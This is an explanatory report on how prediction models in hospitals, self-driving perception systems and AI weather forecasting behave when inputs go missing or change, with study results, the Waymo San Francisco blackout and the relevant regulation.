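Suppose the training records list diabetes for 20% of patients, and a new hospital's records list it for 12%. If diabetes is equally common in both places, the new hospital records cases at only 60% of the old rate. The developer can delete a random 40% of the diabetes entries from the training data and retrain, so that the model learns from records as incomplete as the new hospital's. The developer does not need to know how common diabetes really is. If the new hospital records a larger share of its cases than the old one, deletion cannot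 reproduce its data, but for linear models Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that gives the best weights in either case.

The formula worked well in simulations. In one simulation with two identical inputs, it cut a linear model's error from 1.26 to 0.19, on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of 1. A model trained on the new hospital's own outcomes had an error of 0.18.

The correction formula did not improve predictions on real records. The researchers trained a model at each of two hospitals to predict death within 48 hours and tested it at the other. The unadjusted model had the highest AUROC in both directions, at 0.593 and 0.576, compared with 0.540 and 0.556 for the formula, although the margins of error overlapped. The formula assumes that the two hospitals have similar patients and that entries go missing at random, and neither was likely to be true. If the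 second hospital had fewer diabetics, the formula would treat the difference as poor record-keeping and delete valid entries.

### When the patients change

A hospital faces the same ambiguity when a model's behavior changes suddenly. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that many US hospitals use, after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

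*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals canceled planned operations.

The cancellations explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who left had alerts, the share would have risen only from 9% to about 14%. The rest must have come from patients who were sicker or who resembled sepsis cases in some other way. Wong and colleagues did not check whether the alerts were correct, so the increase does not show that the model had become less accurate.

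The remedy for a failing model depends on why it is failing. A change of record software does not alter the relationship between heart rate and death, so correct mapping restores the model's accuracy. In the spring of 2020, as far as is known, the readings were arriving correctly, so there was nothing to remap. A hospital in that position can raise the alert threshold, retrain the model once it has enough outcomes for the new patients, or switch off the alerts in the meantime. Even correct alerts may be of little use for COVID-19 patients, because many hospitals respond to them with procedures that assume a bacterial infection, and COVID-19 is caused by a virus.

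Retraining is the wrong remedy for a mapping fault because it builds the fault into the model, as with the broken sound in the Facebook app. Staff can often tell the two causes apart by comparing a few patients' records with their bedside monitors. Timing also helps, since a software switch usually affects every patient starting on a known date. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts rose over several weeks, from 9% to 11%, 15%, 21% and then 23%.

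Recent evaluations of the model's second version reveal little about how it performs when inputs are missing. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covered 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions and many alerts were false. The study recommends silencing some alerts to reduce the burden on staff.

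*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance, in a simulation that muted alerts for a time after each one, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, more useful ones. The study also excluded the small share of stays with missing or irregular predictions, which are the stays most likely to show what happens when a data feed fails.

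### What the law asks of developers

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lets developers achieve this through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The article does not specify how much accuracy a system may lose when an input fails.

Under the EU AI Act, medical software counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act's high-risk rules were originally set to apply to medical devices from August 2, 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves that date to August 2, 2028. It also moves the date for systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, which the Act lists separately, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

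Article 15 also requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning in use. A fixed model that leads doctors to order different tests seems to fall outside that rule, though the general duty of resilience could still cover it.

In the United States, the closest equivalent is guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is not legally binding. Its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software recommends telling doctors about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. In the laboratory example, this would mean showing "result not received" beside the risk score. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that manufacturers plan how to monitor performance after release. The FDA can also approve a plan for changes in advance, so that a manufacturer can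 make them without a new application. Such a plan could in principle cover retraining after a hospital changes its record software.

The hospital decides when to replace its record system, and the manufacturer can act only if it learns of the change. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the hospital shares responsibility and must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the AI system's purpose.

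## Driving systems that lose a sensor or a traffic signal

Hospital staff can usually look into a missing test result before anyone acts on a risk score, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 14 meters every second, so developers of self-driving systems have to decide in advance what the car will do when an input disappears. Researchers have studied the loss of a car's own sensors by deleting camera or laser data from recorded drives. Hundreds of driverless cars lost an outside input on the same day in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark.

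### How a model combines cameras and lidar

The perception model in a driving system finds the vehicles, people and obstacles around the car. Cameras record color and texture, which help the model distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, but an image does not directly show distances. Lidar measures distances precisely by timing the reflections of laser pulses, but its measurements are sparse, especially far from the car.

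Many models merge the two in a bird's-eye view, a grid that maps the surroundings from above. Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026), in *MambaFusion*, use 200 by 200 cells, each half a meter wide, so their grid reaches 50 meters from the car on each side. BEVFusion, an older design that many later ones build on, works in four steps, which Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) describe in *SB-BEVFusion*:

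1. One neural network converts the lidar points into a set of numbers for each cell.
2. A second network does the same for the camera images. To put each pixel in the right cell, it has to estimate how far away the object in it is.
3. The model joins the two sets of numbers end to end.
4. Later layers process the joined numbers, correct small misalignments between the sensors, and output a labeled box for each object.

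If the lidar fails, the later layers still need numbers for its half of each cell, and the simplest substitute is zero. But those layers were trained only on cells where both halves came from working sensors. Suppose a layer reports a car when the evidence from the two halves totals at least 8, and a typical car contributes 6 from lidar and 5 from the cameras. If the cameras fail instead, the total is only 6, so the model misses the car even though the lidar measures it as clearly as before. A model trained on lidar alone would have learned a lower threshold.

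Filling the lidar half of the input with zeros can also mislead the model, because the zeros may look much like open space that reflected no laser pulses, just as a failed join in the music-streaming example looked like a subscriber who had stopped listening. Testers often simulate a camera failure with black images, which cause a slightly different problem. The camera network still processes them and produces numbers, but for a kind of scene that was absent from its training data.

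### What the loss costs

Most of these experiments use nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 20-second drives in Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a lidar. The main measure is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. A model scores higher when it finds more objects of ten types and reports fewer that aren't there.

In *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) removed each sensor completely from the test data. The table gives their results for BEVFusion and for three models designed to cope with missing sensors, including their own, MoME. The last row is calculated from the percentages of accuracy that Narayanan and colleagues report for MambaFusion.

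| Model | Both sensors | Lidar missing | Cameras missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion (2023) | 68.5 | 0.2 | 58.8 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 61.7 |
| MoME (2025) | 71.2 | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| MambaFusion (2026) | 74.9 | 50.4 | 63.8 |

Without lidar, BEVFusion detected almost no objects. DETR3D, an older camera-only model, scores 34.9, so the images still contained plenty of useful information. BEVFusion had learned to use them only in combination with lidar. Losing the cameras reduced its performance much less, probably because lidar supplies most of the geometry that the bounding boxes depend on.

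MambaFusion's lead without lidar may come partly from something other than better preparation for missing sensors. It combines images from eight moments, and seeing an object from several positions makes its distance easier to judge. It also processes a mirrored copy of each scene and merges the results, which can raise any model's score.

Losing the cameras lowers average accuracy only slightly, but the loss is larger in some places. Narayanan and colleagues compared BEVFusion with its lidar-only version and found that cameras added 1.4 points within 20 meters of the car but 7.3 points beyond 30 meters. A car without cameras would therefore lose the most accuracy at long range, where it needs to detect objects early when driving fast. Scores also average over all directions, which can understate the effect of losing one camera. The model in *CrossRay3D* (2025) scored 70.0 with everything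 working and 68.5 without its front camera, which covers much of what a car driving forward could hit.

Narayanan and colleagues write that their model preserves "essential safety margins" when a sensor fails, but they measured detection rather than driving. A detection score of 50 might be enough for the car to pull over slowly but not to continue on a highway.

### Source dropout and its price

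The usual remedy is source dropout, which goes back to a system for recognizing hand gestures. *ModDrop* (Neverova, Wolf and colleagues, 2015) combined ordinary video, depth video, body position and sound. It first trained a separate network for each kind of input, then gradually joined the networks while randomly dropping whole inputs, so that the model would learn how the inputs relate while each stayed useful on its own. An earlier version had won a 2014 competition against 16 other teams.

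Newer driving models differ mainly in how often a sensor is hidden during training and how the model handles the missing input. Narayanan and colleagues set the dropout rate at 15%. Essl and colleagues showed their model every training example three times, once with both sensors and once with each alone. They also changed BEVFusion to average the two sensors' sets of numbers instead of joining them. If one sensor is missing, their version passes on the other's numbers unchanged, so the later layers never receive a block of zeros.

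This raised BEVFusion's mAP from 1.1 to 20.0 with lidar missing and from 56.4 to 64.5 with cameras missing. With both sensors working, mAP rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.4, while a broader score that also counts errors in size, direction and speed fell slightly, from 70.3 to 69.7.

In the worked example at the start, training with gaps raised the error on complete data by about a third. That linear model had to use the same weights whether or not X2 was real. Here the software registers which sensor is missing, and the network is flexible enough to learn all three cases. The comparison may still understate the harm to performance on complete data, because Essl and colleagues started with a trained BEVFusion, and the extra training could have improved it anyway.

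The loss of accuracy when all sensors work is clearer in UniBEV, although its design also differs from BEVFusion's in other ways. Li, Ma and Li (2026), in *ModalPatch*, dropped each sensor at random from individual moments of the drives. With no sensors dropped, UniBEV was 4.5 points behind BEVFusion. It was still a point behind when each sensor was missing 10% of the time, but 5.6 points ahead at 30%. A sensor that fails 10% of the time would be unacceptable on a real car, so BEVFusion looks like the better choice by average accuracy alone, and the case for UniBEV depends on how bad the rare failures are.

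### Choosing a decoder for each object

MoME avoids part of this compromise by keeping three decoders, the components that turn sensor data into boxes. One uses lidar, one uses cameras and one uses both. This resembles training a separate model for each pattern of missing inputs.

The difficulty is choosing among the decoders. Park and colleagues first tried running all three and keeping the most confident answer. With both sensors working, mAP fell to 33.4, because the decoders had trained separately and their confidence scores were not comparable. They then trained a router, a small network that uses the sensor data around each possible object to pick one decoder. While training it, they removed the lidar in a third of cases, the cameras in another third and nothing in the rest.

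With both sensors working, the router sent 94% of possible objects to the combined decoder. When lidar was missing, it sent 92% to the camera decoder. The router also handled a partial failure it had not trained on. When the lidar covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, the router sent 62% to the camera decoder, and MoME scored 50.6 compared with 43.9 for CMT. MoME took only 4 milliseconds longer than CMT, which took 270.

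### Brief gaps and altered readings

When a sensor drops out only briefly, recent data can fill the gap. ModalPatch, an add-on for existing detectors, stores the last six sets of sensor data and uses them to predict the missing data. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is, so the detector can give less weight to doubtful parts. With each sensor missing 30% of the time, ModalPatch raised the mean average precision (mAP) of the detector CMT from 42.9 to 58.8.

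This method fills in missing data using past data, and each new prediction relies on earlier ones, so it becomes less reliable as a gap goes on. The test included few long gaps because each sensor had a 30% chance of being missing at each moment, independently of other moments, which makes the average gap only 1.4 moments long. The two sensors also failed independently of each other, so both were missing 9% of the time. That is harsher than most earlier tests, which always left one sensor working, but a loose power cable could disable both for much longer.

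Sensors can also deliver altered data. Heat and vibration gradually shift a camera on its mount, and a one-degree rotation misplaces an object 50 meters away by nearly 0.9 meters on the map. Because no data is missing, the failure is silent. In a simulation with a one-degree rotation and a 10-centimeter shift, an early version of MambaFusion lost 5.3 points on the broader detection score. A component that learns to realign the two maps reduced the loss to 3.2 points.

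Training for missing sensors helped much less with altered ones. Across fog, blur, misalignment and thinned-out lidar, BEVFusion kept 74.9% of its score on average, and the version by Essl and colleagues kept 76.8%. Their software can bypass a sensor identified as missing, but a fogged camera still delivers images, which the model averages with the lidar data as usual.

### The best method depends on what is missing

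Satellite data offer a wider test because the sources are more varied. *On What Depends the Robustness of Multi-source Models to Missing Data* (Mena, Arenas and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built to tolerate missing sources. One task was to identify which of ten crop types grows in a field, using optical satellite images, radar, weather records and the shape of the land. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models, on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over five runs.

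| Missing source | OOD-f | TIMML | ESensI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 72.8 | 71.2 |
| Optical images | 65.2 | 63.3 | 59.5 |
| Radar | 69.9 | 71.4 | 70.2 |
| Weather | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Shape of the land | 73.1 | 72.8 | 71.2 |

Each model is the best in at least one row. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much without margins of error, but a test on tree species in Germany showed a much larger gap. OOD-f was again the best model with all its sources, and also when either optical images or radar were missing. Without aerial photographs, its score fell from 68.0 to 27.1, while TIMML still scored 59.3. An operator who had tested only the loss of satellite data would have chosen the model that performs worst without the photographs.

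Which driving model does better can also depend on which sensor is missing. In the comparison by Essl and colleagues, UniBEV scored higher than their model when lidar was missing (35.0 against 20.0) but lower when cameras were missing (58.2 against 64.5). A single robustness score that averages such cases is useful only if each failure is about as common in use as in the test.

Extra sources sometimes made predictions worse. ESensI identified crops better without weather data, and its score for tree species rose from 62.6 to 65.6 without radar. ESensI combines predictions made separately from each source, so poor predictions from one source can worsen the combined result. Weather data may help show whether a place suits crops, but it is little help in identifying which crop a farmer planted. A model that used only optical images scored 72.8 on crop types, almost as high as the best model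 with all four sources.

How well a model performs with one source alone does not show how much it will lose when that source is missing. In cropland classification, optical images alone scored 81.8 and weather data alone scored 77.8. Yet OOD-f lost 3.4 points without weather data and only 2.2 without optical images, presumably because the other sources overlapped more with the images than with the weather data.

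### San Francisco's dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At those intersections, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had no signal to show who had the right of way, although as far as is known their sensors kept working.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. According to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's cars treat them as four-way stops, where vehicles take turns, and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage. But a car may ask a remote assistance agent, a person at a screen, to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

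In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates driverless taxi services, Waymo (2026) explained that a car that sends a request to an agent waits until the agent answers. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars to its depots because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park or recall cars. The filing does not explain why the surge came so late. One guess is that an unlit signal may be harder to recognize in the dark, since sunset was at about the same time.

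### How many cars stopped

The filing reports that 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that the company logged as needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March city hearing counts at least 63 retrievals. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which confuses stops with cars. The number of different cars that stopped is not public.

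The figure of 1,593 probably overstates how many cars got stuck at dark signals. Waymo points out that it includes stops for traffic jams and other drivers' behavior, and that a car may not have needed the help it received. The filing gives no figure for a normal Saturday, so the increase is unknown. Waymo also declined at the hearing to disclose how long the stops lasted.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes some of the consequences. It lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold.

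The city cautions that its staff did not keep these records to measure Waymo's effects, and that the blackout itself caused much of the disruption. It also believes many incidents went unreported because its staff were busy. The backlog of requests cannot explain one incident, because firefighters had to move a Waymo at the burning substation soon after 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides does not clear the streets, because the cars still have to reach a parking place, often through more dark intersections.

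### One car and a whole fleet

Asking a human agent for help is a sensible fallback for a single car, because the agent answers quickly and a short wait is better than driving into a junction by mistake. But this depends on cars needing help at different times, and in a blackout many need it at once.

An example with illustrative numbers, not Waymo's, shows how quickly that can overwhelm the agents. Suppose 800 cars share ten agents, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help once per 80 minutes of driving, which makes about ten requests a minute, and a car gets its answer in about 30 seconds.

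In the blackout, each car asks once per 16 minutes of driving. The fleet now makes 50 requests a minute, and the line of waiting cars grows by about 30 a minute. Growth slows because a waiting car makes no new requests. It stops when the cars still driving make only as many requests as the agents can answer. If N is the number of cars, C the number of requests that agents can answer per minute, and T the minutes of driving between requests, then

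cars waiting = N - C·T = 800 - 20 × 16 = 480.

At 20 answers a minute, each of these cars waits 24 minutes. The table compares some remedies.

| Illustrative situation | Cars waiting | Time to get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout | 480 | 24 minutes |
| Blackout with 15 agents instead of 10 | 320 | 11 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask half as often | 160 | 8 minutes |
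| Blackout, cars ask a quarter as often | About 6 | 30 seconds |

The queue barely grows until the cars send requests at twice the normal rate, and then it grows quickly. In the example, about 300 cars are waiting after 16 minutes. Waymo's experience that afternoon is consistent with such a threshold, since its cars coped for hours before the backlog formed. Success in small outages was therefore weak evidence that the cars could handle a large one.

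Halving the number of requests helps more than hiring 50% more agents, and it doesn't require keeping extra staff for a rare event. Waymo's actual staffing that evening is not public. In a later post on remote assistance, Waymo (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000, or one for every 43 cars.

The calculation doesn't account for stopped cars blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology center, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent may then tell a car to proceed when it has nowhere to go, and someone has to work out which car to move first. That is hard if the software and the agents treat each car separately.

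### What Waymo changed

Waymo told the CPUC that it had made two changes by the end of January. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's product director said at the March hearing that cars with this information "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

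Marking the region addresses the main cause of the backlog. A single car can't easily tell a citywide blackout from one broken signal or one it has failed to see, but an operator who sees hundreds of similar requests can. Waymo says its cars recognized dark signals correctly in most situations, so many of the waits were probably false abstentions. However, no person then checks the cases where a car has misread the junction. There are no known public figures on how the fleet has performed in a later blackout of similar size.

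Waymo and the city disagree about what regulators should do. Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the agency's new rules need to address. The city wants every operator to have an emergency plan that grows with its fleet, and to test the plan in exercises with local agencies. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

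CPUC staff asked for more information while reviewing a later request from Waymo, and in May 2026 the company described its procedures for rider safety during disruptions, according to a CPUC letter (2026). Other companies' procedures may differ, since an investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found that remote assistance practices vary widely across the industry.

An earthquake would be a harder test because it could cut communications as well as power. A car without a connection would lose another input, the new blackout notice, and could not receive an agent's answer. It would need a fallback that works without either, such as a limit on how long it waits before crossing carefully or pulling out of the way.

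## Weather models when observations stop

A weather center has to issue its forecasts on schedule with whatever data have arrived. Satellites wear out and weather balloons burst early, so meteorologists have long built systems that produce a complete forecast from incomplete observations. Most AI forecasting models start from an estimate of the state of the atmosphere produced by one of these conventional systems. Losing a satellite makes that estimate slightly less accurate but leaves no gaps in it. Some newer AI models take observations directly as input, so losing a satellite leaves them with a missing input.

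### Two routes from observations to a forecast

In meteorology, an analysis is an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a three-dimensional grid that covers the globe. To produce one, a physics-based model forecasts the next few hours, and software then adjusts that forecast to fit incoming observations. *Learning from nature* (2025) explains that physical relationships between variables fill the gaps between instruments.

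The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces the analyses that many AI models use. According to *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF's own AI model, AIFS, has a "hard dependency" on the conventional process that produces them.

ECMWF is also developing GraphDOP, which needs no analysis. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues describe in *AI-DOP* how it takes in 12 hours of readings from satellites, weather stations, balloons and aircraft, and links each reading to the nearest point on an internal grid. The software builds these links anew each time from whatever readings are present. If a satellite stops sending data, its links disappear, and the grid points it used to supply receive less information.

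ObsCast, a Microsoft model for regional forecasts up to 18 hours ahead, instead fills in missing gridded values with zeros. In *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, Zhao, Xiang and colleagues (2026) scale each input to run from -1 to 1, so a zero falls in the middle of the range and a gap can look like an ordinary reading. The same can happen when zeros replace a car's lidar data.

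Other models combine the two routes. Aardvark Weather uses a neural network to turn observations into its own analysis, then forecasts from that. Google's WeatherNext 3 takes a conventional analysis together with hourly satellite images. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) added the images partly because the latest analysis is always 6 to 12 hours old, while the images are about one hour old. Updating the forecast every hour instead of every six made rain forecasts as accurate as they would otherwise have been 2 to 3 hours later. If the images stopped, the model would lose at least that gain, and perhaps more, because an input it was trained to use would be empty.

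### One value with and without an observation

For a single quantity, the analysis is a weighted average of the forecast and the observation:

analysis = forecast + K · (observation - forecast), where K = F / (F + O)

F is the forecast's error variance, and O is the observation's. The observation gets more weight when the forecast is less reliable. These weights are the best possible if the two errors are independent and average zero.

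Suppose the forecast puts the temperature five kilometers above the Atlantic at -10°C, a satellite measures -8°C, and both have an error variance of 1. K is then 1/2, the analysis is -9°C, and its error variance is F·O / (F + O) = 0.5. Without the satellite, the analysis is the forecast, -10°C, with an error variance of 1. An AI model that starts from the analysis receives a plausible temperature in both cases, and the temperature alone doesn't show whether a satellite contributed to it.

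The damage builds up because each forecast starts from the analysis before it. The table is an illustration in which the error variance doubles from one analysis to the next and two satellites like the one above were working before the loss.

| Analyses since the loss | Both satellites working | One lost | Both lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
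| 3 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 2.00 |
| Long run | 0.25 | 0.50 | As bad as guessing from the season |

Losing one satellite raises the error variance by a third at first and eventually doubles it. A one-day test would therefore understate the effect. Losing the second satellite does far more harm than losing the first, so the value of an instrument depends on which others are still working.

### The military satellites and the balloons

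In late June 2025, the US government announced that forecasters would soon lose data from SSMIS, a microwave instrument on the satellites of the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program. Microwaves pass through cloud, so the instrument's images show a hurricane's structure beneath its cloud tops. The Navy's weather center processes the data and passes them to NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency.

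NOAA (2025) first told users that the data would end permanently by June 30, less than a week after the news broke. In a notice on July 1, NOAA (2025) moved the date to July 31 and described the data as one part of "a robust suite" of forecasting tools. The Navy then reversed the decision. Axios' *NOAA will maintain vital satellite data used for hurricane forecasting* (2025) quotes a July 29 NOAA statement that there would be no interruption. Two days later, a Navy spokesperson told Navy Times (*In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026*, 2025) that the center had planned the cutoff as part of a modernization effort but found a way to continue after hearing from other agencies.

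The data were still arriving in August 2026, when NOAA's *FNMOC Power Maintenance* (2026) warned users of a planned four-hour gap. No known public notice confirms whether the Navy stopped sending the data that fall as planned.

The planned cutoff mattered to hurricane forecasters as well as to models, because forecasters look at the microwave images themselves. James Franklin, formerly of the National Hurricane Center, warned that these images often give the first clue that a storm is about to strengthen rapidly. Mediaite's *Meteorologists Sound The Alarm On Trump Admin Cutting Key Forecasting Tool* reports his view that losing them would delay such forecasts. If microwave satellites cross a storm six times a day at even intervals, losing half of the passes lengthens the wait from four hours to eight. The longer wait would barely change a global accuracy score, because few places have a hurricane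 at any one time.

The replacement satellite sent its data through the same Navy center as the older ones. According to MeriTalk, this first satellite of a new military series, WSF-M, became operational in April 2025. That September, a power fault at the center cut off data from both the old and new satellites, as NOAA's *SSMI/S and WSF-M Data Outage* (2025) records. A second satellite is a poor fallback for faults on the ground if its data pass through the same building.

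In its July 2025 notice, NOAA had also pointed to ATMS, a microwave instrument on its own polar-orbiting satellites, as a remaining source. Suomi NPP is one of the satellites that carry it. In August 2026, NOAA announced in *Cessation of Suomi National Polar-orbiting Partnership (S-NPP) data to users* (2026) that all data from that satellite would end on November 1, this time giving users three months to prepare. It told them to move to the similar instruments on NOAA-20 and NOAA-21.

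The National Weather Service also cut weather balloon launches in March 2025 because it was short of staff. It suspended them at Omaha and Rapid City and reduced them from two a day to one at six other sites. That removed ten of roughly 180 daily launches nationwide, or between 5% and 6%. But all eight sites lie between the Rocky Mountains and the Great Lakes, so that region lost a much larger share of its launches.

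### Rerunning forecasts with a source withheld

Meteorologists run data-denial experiments to measure how much a source contributes to forecasts. They repeat weeks or months of past forecasts with one source removed and compare the results with those from the full set of observations. Because they rerun the whole cycle, the results include errors that build up gradually.

ECMWF reran its forecasts of Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in October 2012, with some satellite data withheld. Without polar-orbiting satellites, the reruns gave no useful warning four to five days ahead that the storm would hit the state. Without geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, they still predicted the landfall reasonably well. Tang (2026), in *America Needs Fully-Funded Hurricane Forecasting*, cites a study of dropsondes, instruments that aircraft release into and around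 storms. Computer forecasts of hurricane tracks were more accurate with dropsonde data than without, and the largest gain in accuracy was 24%.

Researchers have tested AI models less than conventional ones. To test an AI model that starts from an analysis, they would have to rerun the conventional system without the missing source, then start the AI model from the poorer analysis. Gupta and Subramaniam (2026) provide indirect evidence in *HealDA*. They replaced the conventional analysis with a less accurate one that a neural network had made directly from observations, and gave it to existing AI forecasting models without retraining them. In one comparison, the resulting forecasts were about as accurate as ECMWF's conventional forecasts for less than 24 hours further ahead. Errors grew at about the same rate as before, so the models carried forward the flaws in their starting point without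 greatly amplifying them.

A loss of less than a day of skill still matters, because conventional forecasting has traditionally gained about one day per decade, according to Rasp and colleagues. Losing one satellite should usually do less damage, since the neural network's analysis differed from the conventional one everywhere.

When a model reads observations directly, researchers can withhold a source by deleting it from the input. *DAWP* (2025) describes tests in which a model predicted future satellite readings with one type of instrument removed or with only one kept. Keeping only ATMS gave the best predictions of the other instruments' readings, better even than keeping those instruments themselves. ATMS therefore shares a lot of information with the others, which makes it a good substitute for them but also means that losing it harms predictions. The model first fills the gaps in its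 input with estimates, and its training became unstable without that step.

*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) examined which observations GraphDOP relies on. At the time, the model's developers had not yet tried withholding sources. The study used the model's derivatives, which show how a small change in each reading would change the forecast, to estimate how much each reading raised or lowered the forecast error. Some microwave channels from ATMS were among the most helpful, but two other ATMS channels made the forecasts worse.

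An observation's importance also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. For temperatures about 1.5 kilometers above the Antarctic coast, balloon temperature readings accounted for about 3% of the effect on one-day forecasts, compared with 2% for one infrared satellite channel. At four days, the balloons' share fell to about 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to 3%. Cutting balloon launches there would therefore mainly affect next-day forecasts, while losing the satellite would mainly affect forecasts several days ahead.

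These figures measure each reading's contribution while all the others are present, so they cannot replace a denial experiment, which shows how well the other readings compensate for its loss. In April 2026, Boucher and colleagues listed "handling the loss of an instrument/channel" among the challenges for GraphDOP's daily trial system.

### When removing a source does no harm

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, tested a Chinese system of the same name that makes its own analyses from satellite and surface data. In a denial experiment, they removed one satellite instrument at a time and ran the system for a year. Errors usually rose, but removing any one of three sources (two Chinese microwave instruments and a set of measurements based on navigation signals) had little effect, and some variables even improved.

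All three had often been missing from the training data. Xu and colleagues suspected that the system had never learned to use them properly, so they trained a second version with simulated readings filling the gaps. This version was more accurate overall but lost much more accuracy when any of the three was missing.

A small loss in a denial experiment can therefore mean either that other sources make up for the missing one or that the model was not using it. An agency that relied on the first version's results might have concluded that it could do without the three sources. The second version probably overstates their importance. Its simulated readings lacked the errors of real instruments, so it may have learned to rely on them too heavily. Xu and colleagues caution against ranking instruments by such tests.

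FuXiWeather2 also uses data from the military SSMIS instrument and Suomi NPP, so the planned cutoffs would remove two of its inputs. Switching to a twin instrument, as NOAA advises, is not automatic either. The system labels each reading with its satellite so that it can learn each satellite's biases, but for ATMS it has labels only for Suomi NPP and NOAA-20. To use NOAA-21, its developers would have to add a label and retrain the system, or label the new readings as coming from another satellite.

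Removing some inputs during training could prepare a model for some of these losses, much as source dropout does in driving systems. Zhao and colleagues randomly removed station readings while training the part of ObsCast that makes analyses. This prepares it for scattered gaps among weather stations, but not necessarily for the loss of an entire satellite.

### When the analysis itself changes

A model that starts from an analysis has a different weakness, because the center that produces the analysis regularly upgrades its software. After an upgrade, the same weather yields slightly different numbers, so the model's input changes even when the new numbers are more accurate.

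Suppose an upgrade removes a warm bias of 0.5°C near the ground from a weather model's starting values. A model trained to predict thermometer readings would keep subtracting half a degree, making its forecasts too cold. A model trained to predict the next analysis would treat the cooler starting values as a real change in the weather.

Developers can limit such errors because they know the date of an upgrade in advance. ECMWF switched to a new version, cycle 50r1, on May 12, 2026, and had already produced experimental data with it from January 20. Rasp and colleagues added those data to WeatherNext 3's training set and continued training on the live data up to June 30. The new version supplied 162 days, about 4% of the ECMWF operational data they used, which go back to 2016. None of those days fell between July and mid-January, so the training set had no autumn analyses from the new version.

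Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2, had no training data from the new version. Its temperature forecasts in July and early August 2026 were still about as accurate as those of ECMWF's updated AI model, which had some such data, so the upgrade evidently did not severely reduce its accuracy. But the two models differ in many other ways and the comparison covered only six weeks, so it can't show how much accuracy WeatherNext 2 lost.

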